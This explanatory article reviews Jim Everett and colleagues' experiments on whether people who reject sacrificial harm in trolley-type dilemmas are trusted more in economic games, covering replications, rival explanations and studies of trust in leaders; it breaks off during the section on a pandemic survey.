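# Jim A. C. Everett's research on how moral judgments about sacrifice affect trust

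## Are people who refuse to sacrifice one life for five trusted more?

Jim A. C. Everett, a moral psychologist at the University of Kent, studies how people judge someone's character from that person's moral views. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people place more trust in someone who refuses to kill one person to save five than in someone who would do it. In the case they used most, participants rated the refuser as more moral and more trustworthy, and sent that person more money in an economic game. The researchers suspected that moral intuition so often forbids the sacrifice because refusing makes a person more attractive to cooperate with.

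### The footbridge case and its two labels

Their main test case goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. Adam is standing on a footbridge over the tracks, next to a very large stranger. If Adam pushes the stranger off, the stranger's body will stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five. The dilemma is whether Adam should push him.

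Psychologists call a hypothetical case in which harming one person would save several a sacrificial dilemma. They count "yes, push" as a utilitarian judgment, because utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. They count "no" as a deontological judgment, after theories in which duties, rights or rules can make an act wrong even when its results are good. Everett's papers often use "consequentialist" instead of "utilitarian" for the "yes" answer.

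These are labels for answers. Someone can refuse to push because the idea is horrible, without any view about duty, or approve of pushing without caring much about the welfare of strangers. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that such dilemmas reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgment in the philosophers' sense. Part of the evidence comes from a 2015 study he ran with Everett and three others. People who approved of the sacrifice were no more impartial than people who rejected it, and they were less averse to harming others in everyday situations where no greater good was at stake. So the usual summary of the 2016 findings, that people trust deontologists more, is loose. Participants knew only each target's (the person they evaluated) answer to one dilemma and a one-line reason for it.

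Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum had already found, in *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing* (2013), that observers see people who refuse the sacrifice as more empathic and of better moral character than people who approve of it. But raters have nothing at stake, and people do not always act on the opinions they report. Everett and colleagues therefore added a test in which participants decided how much money to entrust to the person they were judging.

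### How the trust game works

The trust game has two players, an investor and a receiver. The investor gets some money and chooses how much of it, if any, to send to the receiver. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent. The receiver then decides how much to give back, and may keep everything.

Suppose the investor has 30 cents and sends 20, which the experimenter triples to 60. If the receiver returns half, the investor finishes with the 10 cents kept plus the 30 returned, which is 10 more than the original 30. If the receiver returns only a quarter, the investor finishes with 25 cents and would have done better to send nothing. An investor who expects a purely selfish receiver should send nothing. In practice, people typically send about half of what they have, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025).

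If the investor sends *x* cents and the receiver returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the investor ends up with 30 − *x* + 3*rx* cents, or 30 + (3*r* − 1)*x*. The investor gains by sending money only when 3*r* is above 1, so the receiver has to return more than a third of the tripled sum.

In Study 1b, the second of the 2016 experiments, participants predicted on average that the deontological target would return 43% of the money received and the utilitarian target 24%. Because the money sent was tripled, an investor would get back about 1.29 cents for each cent sent to the deontological target and 0.72 cents for each cent sent to the utilitarian one. An investor who believed these predictions and cared only about money would therefore send everything to the deontological target and nothing to the utilitarian one.

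Tripling is only an example here, because Everett and colleagues write only that the experimenter multiplies the money "by some amount". Tripling is the usual choice, but Everett and other colleagues doubled the transfers when they used the game with the same 30-cent stake in *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018). Doubling raises the break-even share to one half, and neither forecast would then justify sending any money.

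### What participants did

The first three studies all recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Study 1a, 195 people read the footbridge case and then the judgments of two other workers. One said Adam should push, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other said he should not, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Half the participants read the utilitarian judgment first. All of them rated both workers on seven-point scales and then gave their own answer to the dilemma. Roughly seven in ten said Adam should not push.

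Participants rated the deontological target as more moral (*d* = 1.1) and more trustworthy (*d* = 1.07). Here *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so a single sentence of moral opinion produced very large differences.

In Study 1b, 219 people made the same ratings, and the gaps were nearly the same size. The study also added a trust game for hypothetical money, in which participants always played the investor and could send each target up to 30 cents. They also predicted how much each target would return and said which of the two they would rather play with.

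Participants in this design saw the two targets side by side, differing in one respect, so they could easily guess that the experimenter expected them to treat the targets differently. Because the money was imaginary, they also had nothing to lose by going along. In Study 1c, Everett and colleagues addressed both problems by having each of the 144 participants play with only one target, for real money. They based the bonuses on the average amount returned by people who had actually made each judgment.

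| | Study 1b: hypothetical money, both targets | Study 1c: real money, one target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money sent to the deontological target | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the money sent to the utilitarian target | 40% | 40% |
| Effect size for money sent | *d* = 0.73 | *d* = 0.46 |
| Predicted return, deontological target | 43% | 28% |
| Predicted return, utilitarian target | 24% | 21% |
| Participants who would rather play with the deontological target | 80% | 74% |

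The effect was still present in Study 1c, a harder test, but it was smaller than in Study 1b, where participants sent about 19 cents to the deontological target and 12 cents to the utilitarian one. Study 1c changed both the money and the design, so it is unclear from these two studies which change reduced the effect.

In Study 1c, participants sent more than half their money to one target and 40% to the other, although on average they predicted that the targets would return only 28% and 21% of what they received. Even if the experimenters tripled the money, an investor would need a third of it back to break even. Some participants may have been much more optimistic than average. Others were probably just being generous, or thought it rude to send nothing. Transfers in this game are a rough measure of trust because other motives also affect them.

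Later data suggest that refusing the sacrifice has a modest effect on how much money people entrust to someone. Everett and colleagues repeated Study 1c inside a larger experiment, with 377 people in the footbridge conditions. The gap in trustworthiness ratings was again large (*d* = 0.89), but the gap in transfers was smaller (*d* = 0.31). The 2018 experiment in *The costs of being consequentialist* combined the footbridge case with a dilemma about testing a vaccine on people, and participants again sent more money to those who rejected the sacrifice (*d* of about 0.23). The vaccine dilemma produced that difference, however, and the footbridge case alone showed no reliable gap in transfers. Everett and the other researchers suspected that Mechanical Turk workers had by then seen the footbridge case too many times. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not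 test it.

### Participants who approved of the push

Most participants rejected the sacrifice themselves, and people tend to trust those who make the same moral judgment as they do (the similarity effect). In a sample where seven in ten say "don't push", this effect could make participants trust the deontological target more on average, even if nothing about deontological judgments themselves increased trust.

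The minority who approved of the push mostly showed no preference between the two targets. If agreement fully explained the preference for the deontological target, this minority should have favored the utilitarian target as strongly as the majority favored the deontological one. In Study 1a, they rated the two targets almost identically on morality (*d* = 0.07) and trustworthiness (*d* = 0.04). In Study 1b, the amounts they sent the two targets did not differ significantly, and they predicted a higher return from the deontological target (*d* = 0.34). Among participants who called pushing "not at all wrong", 35% wanted the deontological partner, while only 6% of those who called it "very wrong" wanted the utilitarian one.

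The one exception was the "not at all wrong" group in Study 1b, who rated the utilitarian target as more moral. But in the larger repeat of Study 1c, participants who approved of the push rated the *deontological* target as more moral (*d* = 0.55) and sent the two targets similar amounts. Everett and colleagues took the overall pattern as evidence against a mere similarity effect.

The word "mere" matters because similarity still plays a substantial part in the explanation Everett and his colleagues lean toward. They suggest that people like those who agree with them and also like deontologists, and that these two preferences cancel out for participants who approve of the push. If the preferences simply add, they must be about equal in strength to cancel out in this minority, so agreement would account for about half of the preference the majority showed. The size of the overall effect would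 also depend on who was in the sample, and would shrink as the proportion of people willing to push went up.

Some of the "no preference" results also rest on little data. About 40 of the 144 people in Study 1c approved of the push, which leaves roughly 20 facing each target. With groups that small, a test can reliably detect only a very large difference, around *d* = 0.9. The difference between their transfers to the two targets was *d* = 0.25, too small for such a test to distinguish from zero, but about the same size as the difference in predicted returns for the whole sample (*d* = 0.26). Studies 1a and 1b provide better evidence because each participant judged both targets. The case for similarity has since grown stronger, as Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that people on each side favored those who shared their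 view.

### An independent replication

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, ran the first outside test of the finding, using a hypothetical trust game and a hypothetical public goods game with four players. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player is tempted to let the others do it. In both games, participants expected more from people who rejected the sacrifice, so the effect does not depend on the particular game that Everett and colleagues chose. FORRT's entry on *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, in a catalog of replication attempts, lists the result as a successful replication.

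Bostyn and Roets also compared how the two kinds of people behaved in the games, and the results qualified the original finding. People who had rejected the sacrifice cooperated more in the public goods game than people who had approved of it, but they were no more trustworthy in the trust game. The extra trust placed in them was warranted only in the public goods game, at least when no real money was at stake.

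Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, ran the trust game for real money, using a version of the footbridge case in which Adam would drop the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. Investors could keep 20 cents or send it to a receiver, in which case the experimenters tripled it to 60. Investors again put more trust in people who rejected the sacrifice. But among the 72 receivers, who had answered the dilemma themselves, those who had rejected the sacrifice returned no more than those who had approved of it (33.2% of the money on average, against 34.4%). An investor who sent the 20 cents could expect to get about 20 cents back from either group.

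## Why would refusing the sacrifice make someone look trustworthy?

Everett and colleagues explain the extra trust by partner choice, the evolutionary idea that a trait spreads when it leads others to choose those who have it as cooperative partners. They also use this idea to explain why people's first reaction to a sacrificial dilemma is so often to forbid the sacrifice, even though allowing it would save more lives.

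### The partner choice argument

The argument starts from the claim that people choose partners they can rely on, and that people who aren't chosen miss out on the gains from cooperation. Good evidence from outside the trolley literature supports this claim. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) collect evidence that hunter-gatherers often favor generous hunters over the most skillful ones, and that online buyers favor sellers with a reputation for honesty. In economic games, many people prefer a partner who has behaved fairly to the one with the most money.

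Another explanation is that refusing the sacrifice signals reliability. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. Refusing to push may also show a horror of hurting people, which is reassuring in a partner. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that a utilitarian might at some point "decide to break the rule in my interaction with you".

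If refusal does signal reliability, people should prefer refusers as partners. The experiments test this step. The argument's final step is the historical claim that, over many generations, others chose refusers more often, so refusers did better and the tendency to refuse became the human default. No experiment with Mechanical Turk workers can test that claim. The preference for refusers supports the argument in the sense that a preference for utilitarians would have refuted it.

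But people would show the same preference if the intuition had come first, for some unrelated reason, because those who already feel that pushing is wrong will think less of someone who approves of it. Capraro and colleagues mention two other possible origins of the intuition. Rules such as "don't kill" may be shortcuts that spare people from working out consequences they cannot foresee, or they may help people avoid being condemned and punished by onlookers.

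### Cooperating without looking

Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) built a model, the envelope game, in which refusing to weigh consequences makes someone a more attractive partner. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope showing whether the cost of cooperating this time is low or high. She may open it before deciding whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, then continues or ends the relationship. Hoffman told ZME Science that a genuine altruist "would never open the envelope".

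Suppose, for example, that the first player gains 10 points in the long run from keeping the relationship. Betraying her partner usually gains her 2 points, but one time in ten it gains her 20. If she looks, she will cooperate when the temptation is small and betray him when it is large. If he gains 1 point from a round of cooperation and loses 15 from a betrayal, he averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 points per round with a partner who looks. He should therefore leave as soon as he sees her open the envelope, even if she cooperates that time.

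Knowing this, she does better by not looking. If she opened the envelope and took whatever it offered, she would gain 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points on average but lose a relationship worth 10. Cooperating without looking is therefore stable, because neither player can gain by switching to another strategy. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, found that a similar logic applies in a game people play only once.

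Everett and colleagues suggest that deontological intuitions are a form of cooperating without looking, meaning without checking what one could gain by defecting. On this reading, the target who weighs five lives against one has looked, while the target who says killing is wrong "even if it has good consequences" has declined to. The comparison is loose because a player who looks sees what she could gain for herself, whereas the target who approves of pushing gains nothing by it. Observers would have to assume that someone who calculates on behalf of strangers will also calculate on her own behalf.

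### Pushing, dropping and diverting

Pushing a man off a bridge is a violent assault, so participants might have been wary of anyone who approves of violence. Study 3 (101 people) replaced the push with the trapdoor case, in which Adam flips a switch to drop the stranger onto the tracks. Study 4a (122 people) used the switch case, in which Adam diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. Both studies had the same design as Study 1b, with hypothetical money and both targets side by side.

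| | Footbridge (Study 1b) | Trapdoor (Study 3) | Switch (Study 4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who rejected the sacrifice | 73% | 61% | 27% |
| Share of the money sent to the deontological target | 63% | 67% | 53% |
| Share of the money sent to the utilitarian target | 40% | 56% | 59% |
| Predicted return, deontological target | 43% | 41% | 34% |
| Predicted return, utilitarian target | 24% | 34% | 37% |

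In the trapdoor study, which removed the push, the gap in transfers fell from 23 percentage points to 11, mostly because participants sent more to the utilitarian target. Aversion to violence may therefore explain much of the original effect, but it does not explain all of it, since 65% of participants still preferred to play with the deontological target. In the switch case, participants treated the two targets about equally, and the small differences in the utilitarian target's favor were not statistically significant.

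Everett and colleagues had predicted this from the difference between a means and a side effect. In the footbridge and trapdoor cases, the plan fails without the stranger's body. In the switch case, the plan would work better if the side track were empty, so the worker's death is a side effect. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even where causing it as a means is not. Following Immanuel Kant, they add that using someone as a mere means denies that person's standing as a free being. If people want partners who would never use them this way, they should trust someone less for approving of the push but not for approving of the diversion.

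Study 4b, the larger experiment that included the repeat of Study 1c, gave 740 people either the footbridge or the switch case. In the footbridge case, 70% would rather have played with the deontological target, but in the switch case 64% preferred the utilitarian one. The gap in trustworthiness ratings was *d* = 0.89 in the footbridge case and *d* = 0.05 in the switch case. Transfers did not differ reliably in the switch case either, though participants still rated the person who would not divert the trolley as slightly more moral (*d* = 0.23).

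The comparison is complicated by participants' preference for people who agree with them, because most people would divert the trolley and most would not push. Everett and colleagues suggest that among participants who approve of the sacrifice, this preference and a liking for deontologists cancel out. If so, the average gap in trustworthiness ratings is proportional to the share of participants who reject the sacrifice, which was 70% in the footbridge case and 28% in the switch case. The gap should therefore have fallen from 0.89 to about 0.36 even if nobody cared about the difference between means and side effects. It fell to 0.05, so by this rough estimate agreement explains more than half of the drop and something else about the switch case explains the rest.

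That something could be the stranger's safety before Adam involved him, rather than the use of a person as a means. The worker on the side track is already on the rails, like the other five, while the stranger on the bridge was in no danger. Nicolas Baumard and Mark Sheskin, whose work Everett and colleagues draw on, argue that people respect what others already have, including their safety, and favor nobody when all are equally exposed to danger. The two cases differ in several ways, and Bostyn and colleagues later pointed out that research on trust had used only a limited set of dilemmas and had not tested how far specific features of the situation change the effect.

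### The trapped soldier

In the trolley cases, following the rule against killing also means respecting the potential victim. Study 5 used a case that separates the two. A soldier is caught in a trap, and his leader, Harry, cannot free him. Enemy troops are closing in and will torture the soldier to death. He begs Harry not to leave him to the enemy, and Harry must decide whether to stab him in the heart.

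In Study 5a, 75% of the 145 participants approved of the killing. They sent 64% of their money to a target who also approved and 51% to a target who said that killing is just wrong (*d* = 0.33). They also expected the approving target to return a larger share (37% against 28%), and 59% would rather have played with that target. Yet they rated the target who refused to kill as more moral (*d* = 0.47). Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ reliably.

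The target who approved of the killing had justified it as a way to reduce suffering, which is also a utilitarian reason. In Study 5b (454 people), Everett and colleagues therefore had the soldier plead either "Please, kill me" or "Please, don't kill me", and they varied the reasons targets gave. Some targets wanted to reduce overall suffering, some said killing is wrong, and some said Harry had a duty to respect the soldier's wishes. Participants rated targets who sided with the soldier as more moral and more trustworthy, and sent them more money, but predicted returns and the choice of partner did not differ reliably. Among targets who sided with the soldier, the reason they gave made no detectable difference.

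Everett and colleagues conclude from this that respect for persons earns more trust than rigid rule-following. They compare people's intuitions to contractualism, the theory that right acts follow principles people could fairly agree on as equals. The money results in Study 5 fit the conclusion about respect better than the moral ratings in Study 5a. Participants' agreement with the target may also play a part, because those who themselves went against the soldier's wishes showed no preference for targets who honored them.

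The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the envelope game. The target who says killing is wrong whatever the soldier wants corresponds to the player who doesn't look, yet that target received less money in Study 5a. The two ideas are compatible if people want a partner to be unconditionally committed to them and care less about commitment to a rule. A partner who promises never to override your wishes for the sake of something else is promising to cooperate without looking, and Harry can keep that promise by killing the soldier who asks to die.

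### Utilitarians who find the choice hard

Study 2 tested whether people distrust utilitarians for approving of the sacrifice or for seeming to feel no reluctance about it. Each of 292 participants saw one target who had answered the footbridge case and called the decision either "very easy" or "very difficult". Someone who approves of pushing but finds the decision very difficult presumably also feels the pull of the rule against killing. If people base their trust on that feeling, they should trust this person more than someone who approves of pushing and finds the decision very easy.

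Finding the decision difficult improved the utilitarian target's moral rating (*d* = 0.55). The improvement in trustworthiness was smaller and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.31), and difficulty had no detectable effect on the money participants sent. Everett and colleagues were unsure whether transfers are just a noisier measure or whether people's judgments of character really differ from their decisions about money. Noise is a serious possibility because, with about 70 people for each version of the utilitarian target, the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.5 or larger, and the overall difference in transfers between utilitarian and deontological targets was just *d* = 0.31.

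### Predictability as a rival explanation

Martin Turpin, then a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, and his colleagues proposed that people prefer those who refuse the sacrifice because they know what to expect from them. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) presented four studies, and the finished 2021 paper had six, with 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani people, members of a traditional society in Papua. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes the designs. In the first study, participants read stories about a trolley and a bomb, in which a person either sacrificed someone to save five others or did nothing, and rated how moral and predictable that person was. Later studies added milder cases, such as pulling a switch, and asked participants what they would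 do themselves. For the Dani, who do not have railways, the researchers replaced the trolley with a falling tree.

Participants in both societies saw the person who made the sacrifice as less predictable and less moral. When the researchers made that person's actions seem more predictable, participants no longer rated the person who refused as more moral. According to Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021), predictability still contributed to moral ratings after the researchers controlled for participants' own choices, so agreement with the person's choice does not explain the whole link between predictability and moral ratings.

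Six related studies with 2,646 people support the idea. In *Better the Two Devils You Know, Than the One You Don’t*, Walker (2020) compared people who committed an assault for no intelligible reason with people who had an intelligible reason for committing both the same assault and a theft. Participants rated the second group as more predictable and more moral, although that group had done more wrong.

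Predictability explains the switch case simply. Most people would divert the trolley, so someone who approves of diverting it is doing what observers expect, and observers need no view about means and side effects. Respect for persons explains the soldier case better. A target who condemns killing even when the victim begs for it should be the easiest to predict, yet participants sent that target less money. The predictability account also has trouble explaining why utilitarians who found the decision very difficult got a better moral rating, since hesitation hardly makes someone easier to predict.

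Predictability alone cannot justify trust in a trust game, because a receiver who always keeps everything is perfectly predictable, and nobody should send him money. Predictability can help only someone whom observers already expect to behave decently. Turpin and colleagues measured moral ratings but not transfers, and Everett and colleagues did not measure predictability, so neither set of experiments directly tests the two explanations against each other.

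### Is the signal accurate?

All these explanations are about what observers believe. Capraro and colleagues used the trapdoor case to compare beliefs with behavior. In their trust game, 69.2% of investors sent their 20 cents to a receiver who had rejected the sacrifice, and 57.7% sent it to one who had approved of it. But the two groups of receivers returned about the same share.

They then tried the dictator game, in which one player gets 20 cents and decides how much to give to a stranger. A group of 695 people learned someone else's answer to the trapdoor case, guessed how much that person would give, and earned 20 cents if they guessed right. On average, they expected refusers to give 30% and people who approved of the sacrifice to give 24%. Among the 146 people who actually had money to give, refusers gave 22% and approvers gave 24%, so the guesses were too high only for refusers.

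Starting from even odds, Capraro and colleagues calculated a probability of more than 90% in each game that the two groups behaved alike. But that calculation compares no difference with a wide range of possible differences, so it is poor at ruling out small ones. The trust game had only 72 receivers, so refusers could be slightly more trustworthy than the others without the experiment showing it.

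The result doesn't challenge the preference for refusers, but it weakens the evolutionary explanation for it. If refusers are no better as partners, people who choose them gain nothing, and Capraro and colleagues argue that observers would eventually learn this and refusers would lose their advantage. The advantage can last only if refusal is a reliable signal of trustworthiness, and Everett and colleagues consider two mechanisms from biology that could keep it reliable. A signal can be hard to fake because it depends directly on the underlying quality, as a refusal might depend on a real aversion to harm. Or sending it can be worse for dishonest people, because someone who preaches "always be honest" and then lies looks like a hypocrite.

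Neither mechanism is very strong when a person only answers a question about a trolley. People can evidently adjust their answers to suit their audience. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, had Chinese students prepare for an imaginary job interview. Students gave more deontological answers when the job called for warmth and more utilitarian answers when it called for competence.

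A refuser gains whenever others choose him, even if he is no more trustworthy than anyone else. The trait can therefore spread for as long as observers trust the signal, which may be a long time if the mistake does them little harm. In the trust game that Capraro and colleagues ran, investors roughly broke even with either group. Preferring refusers cost them almost nothing, so they would have had little reason from experience to stop.

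The signal could also be accurate about something these games do not measure. Refusers did contribute more in the hypothetical public goods game that Bostyn and Roets ran, and Capraro and colleagues suggest that they may be more loyal to members of their own group. The trust game and the dictator game measure generosity, while refusing to push is a choice not to do harm. A partner who would never hurt you may be no more generous than anyone else. If a harmful partner was a greater danger than a stingy one for most of human history, preferring refusers could have helped people then, even if it earns them no extra money in a game played for 20 cents.

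## When are people who make utilitarian judgments trusted as much or more?

The preference for people who refuse the sacrifice can disappear or reverse when participants would also choose the sacrifice. It also weakens when the dilemma is about helping strangers rather than harming someone, and it can reverse when the person being judged is a political leader.

### Trusting people who agree

Bostyn and colleagues tested how agreement affects trust in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before data collection begins. They recruited 1,400 North Americans on Mechanical Turk and kept 930 after exclusions. Each participant played nine trust games as the investor, with 10 credits to send, and the partner received triple the amount sent. In the first game, participants knew nothing about their partner. In the other eight, they learned how the partner had answered a dilemma.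 Four partners had given the utilitarian answer and four the deontological one. Participants rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5, chose how many credits to send, and then gave their own answer.

All the dilemmas were versions of one story. A doctor works in a military hospital near the front, and gas is leaking into a room of patients whom nobody can evacuate. The ventilation system can clear the room, but only by blowing the gas onto a single soldier nearby. Bostyn and colleagues varied five details:

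- whether the gas would kill or only cause severe pain
- whether there were three patients or ten
- whether the doctor had caused the leak
- whether venting the gas required pressing a button or leaving one alone
- whether the doctor used the soldier to start the ventilation

With two options for each detail, there were 32 versions.

Participants who would vent the gas trusted utilitarian partners 1.22 points more than deontological ones, while participants who would not vent it trusted utilitarian partners 0.79 points less. The first group also sent utilitarian partners 2.66 credits more, and the second sent them 1.49 credits less. Both groups placed more trust in partners who agreed with them than in an unknown partner, and less in partners who disagreed. Because most participants would vent the gas, utilitarian partners were trusted more overall.

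### How many utilitarians it takes

Bostyn and colleagues' estimates imply that participants would trust utilitarian partners more on average if more than roughly 39% of participants were utilitarian themselves, although the researchers did not calculate this threshold. If a share *p* of participants would vent the gas, the average advantage of utilitarian partners is 1.22*p* − 0.79(1 − *p*), or 2.01*p* − 0.79 points, which is zero when *p* is about 39%. The same calculation for credits gives 36%, and including the excluded participants lowers the two figures to 36% and 33%.

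If agreement were the only influence, the threshold would be 50%. The estimates fit an agreement effect of about 1 point in either direction, plus a preference in both groups of about 0.2 points for utilitarian partners. So in the hospital dilemma, agreement mattered nearly five times as much as which answer the partner gave.

The 39% figure isn't a reliable guide to other dilemmas. In the larger 2016 study of the switch case, 72% approved of the sacrifice, so the formula would give the utilitarian target an advantage of about 0.66 points on a five-point scale. But the two targets' trustworthiness ratings were almost equal.

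### Using the soldier as a means

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett argued in 2016 that people distrust those who would use someone as a mere means. The registered report gives this explanation little support, because it made no detectable difference whether the doctor used the soldier. However, the test differed somewhat from the footbridge case. In the versions that count as instrumental, an alarm prompts the soldier to switch on the ventilation, and he does not know that the gas will reach him. The doctor needs him to act but does not need him to die, since the patients would still be safe if he escaped in time. The result is therefore better evidence against the idea that people generally distrust those who use others as tools than against the idea that they distrust those who would make someone's death the means of rescue.

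The analysis could also have missed an indirect effect. If using the soldier makes people less willing to vent the gas, utilitarian partners would lose trust because fewer people agreed with them, but an analysis that holds participants' own answers constant would not show this loss. Bostyn and colleagues found signs of such an effect in another part of their analysis. Whether the doctor had to press a button affected trust only when they left participants' own answers out.

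The number of patients and the severity of the harm had small but consistent effects. Participants who would vent the gas preferred utilitarian partners by 1.31 points when there were ten patients and by 1.13 when there were three. The preference was 1.26 points when the gas was lethal and 1.16 when it only caused pain, although Bostyn and colleagues had thought people might be more suspicious of a partner who accepted a death.

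### Does agreement explain the earlier results?

A single dilemma in which most people favor the sacrifice is a narrow basis for a general claim, but Bostyn and colleagues had also run a pilot study with 272 people. It used the footbridge case and a dilemma about flooding a small town to save a larger one. Overall, participants favored deontologists in the footbridge case and utilitarians in the flooding case. In both cases, participants on each side trusted people who shared their judgment more than those who didn't. By contrast, in the 2016 studies, most participants who approved of the push had no clear preference.

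The large number of exclusions probably matters little, since the main results were the same when Bostyn and colleagues included everyone. Of the 470 people excluded, 425 had failed one question about the rules of the game, and the researchers later thought they might have worded that question confusingly.

The order of the questions is a bigger worry, because participants gave their own answer only after rating the partner and sending credits. Someone who has just entrusted eight credits to a partner may be more likely to endorse that partner's view, which would exaggerate the effect of agreement. Judging eight partners in a row also makes the difference between the two answers hard to ignore.

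In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber, Savulescu and Crockett asked for participants' own judgments first. Their Study 2 (953 participants) still found a large preference for people who rejected the sacrifice (*d* = 1.04 for a combined rating of morality and trustworthiness). The preference remained when they controlled for how wrong participants thought the sacrifice was.

This control accounts for the possibility that people who condemn the sacrifice rate everyone higher or lower. It does not remove the extra trust that people place in a target who agrees with them, which matters because 69% of these participants rejected the sacrifice. The better test is again to compare how each group rates each kind of target. According to Bostyn and colleagues, each group favored targets who shared its judgment in all three of the 2018 studies that used sacrificial dilemmas. They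 add that agreement could also explain the trapped soldier case, since most participants there approved of the killing.

In Study 3 of a 2018 paper (485 people), only participants who had made non-utilitarian judgments clearly favored partners who judged as they did. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Among non-utilitarian participants, 73% cooperated with a non-utilitarian partner and 55% with a utilitarian one. Utilitarian participants cooperated with 81% of utilitarian partners and 72% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only about 130 participants were utilitarian, so the study could easily have missed a real preference of that size.

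### Harming people and helping them

Sacrificial dilemmas cover only part of utilitarianism. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane, Everett and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the theory departs from ordinary morality. It allows people to harm an innocent person to bring about a greater good (instrumental harm). It also requires them to give everyone's welfare equal weight, with no priority for themselves, their family or their friends (impartial beneficence).

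In utilitarian theory, impartial concern for everyone's welfare goes with a willingness to sacrifice people, because someone whose only aim is to maximize total welfare has no reason to spare a victim whose death would increase it. But a person can want to help everyone equally and still think some ways of doing so are forbidden, and another can approve of sacrificing a stranger without being willing to give up anything for strangers.

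Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm separately. One item on impartial beneficence concerns whether a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. The two attitudes were independent in the general population but tended to go together among moral philosophers. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, and acceptance of instrumental harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits. Observers might therefore judge the two attitudes differently.

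### A worse friend but a better president

The four studies in *The costs of being consequentialist* tested this with 2,086 participants. In Study 1 (192 people), some participants read about Janet, who could spend the weekend either cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families after a flood. Others read about Susan, who had won $2,000 and could pay for either her grandson's car repairs or mosquito nets in countries with malaria. The utilitarian choice was to help the larger number of strangers.

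Participants thought that a woman who helped strangers was just as moral as one who helped her family (5.93 against 5.91 on a seven-point scale), but less trustworthy (5.60 against 6.02) and much less loyal (4.64 against 6.55). They expected the woman who helped strangers to be a worse friend and spouse but an equally good boss, and they preferred her as President of the United States.

In the later studies, some participants judged a person who had said what a woman called Amy should do in a dilemma of this kind. Others judged a person who had answered a sacrificial dilemma. The table shows the ratings from the family dilemmas.

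| | Friend: favored family | Friend: favored strangers | Political leader: favored family | Political leader: favored strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 6.10 | 5.05 | 4.53 | 5.13 |
| Study 2 | 5.39 | 4.78 | 4.08 | 4.46 |
| Study 3 | 5.39 | 4.88 | 4.50 | 4.51 |
| Study 4 | 5.38 | 4.54 | 4.16 | 4.43 |

People who made utilitarian judgments were at a disadvantage as friends every time. Their advantage as leaders was statistically significant only in Studies 1 and 2, and in Study 1 only in Susan's case. In Study 4 (456 people), the difference was *d* = 0.16, too small to detect reliably with the roughly 230 people who judged the family dilemma. Study 3 had a similar number of people judging that dilemma and found practically no difference.

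Favoring strangers over family had no detectable effect on how participants treated the target in economic games. In Study 2, they sent 18.5 of their 30 cents to a target who favored family and 18.6 to one who favored strangers. They expected the target who favored strangers to return more (38% against 33%), which makes sense because the investor in a trust game is a stranger. Everett and his coauthors suspect that participants' liking for people who are loyal to their families offset this self-interested reason to send more. In Study 3's Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% cooperated with a target who favored family and 72% with one who favored strangers. When the target had instead judged a sacrificial dilemma, 73% cooperated with one who rejected the sacrifice and 57% with one who approved of it.

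Study 4 offers a possible reason for the difference. Participants thought that a person who approved of a sacrifice had much more strategic motives than one who rejected it (5.38 versus 2.43 on a seven-point scale). In the family dilemma, they saw no such difference and rated the person who favored strangers as more altruistic (5.18 versus 4.08). Participants may have seen approving of a sacrifice as calculating and helping strangers as kind, even if a friend might resent it.

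A friend or spouse is supposed to favor us, but a president is not supposed to favor relatives, which would explain why the same judgment is a drawback in a friend and sometimes an advantage in a leader. Everett and his coauthors expected this advantage to have a limit, because they thought people might want leaders to be impartial among citizens but still put their own country first.

### Leaders during the pandemic

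During the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett tested this with dilemmas that governments were facing. In November and December 2020, Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and more than thirty colleagues surveyed 23,929 people in 22 countries on six continents for another registered report, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021).

Three of the dilemmas were about instrumental harm: whether to give younger people priority for scarce ventilators, whether to consider lifting a lockdown, and whether to make contact-tracing devices compulsory. The other two were about impartial beneficence: whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever in the world it would do the most good, or give its own citizens priority.

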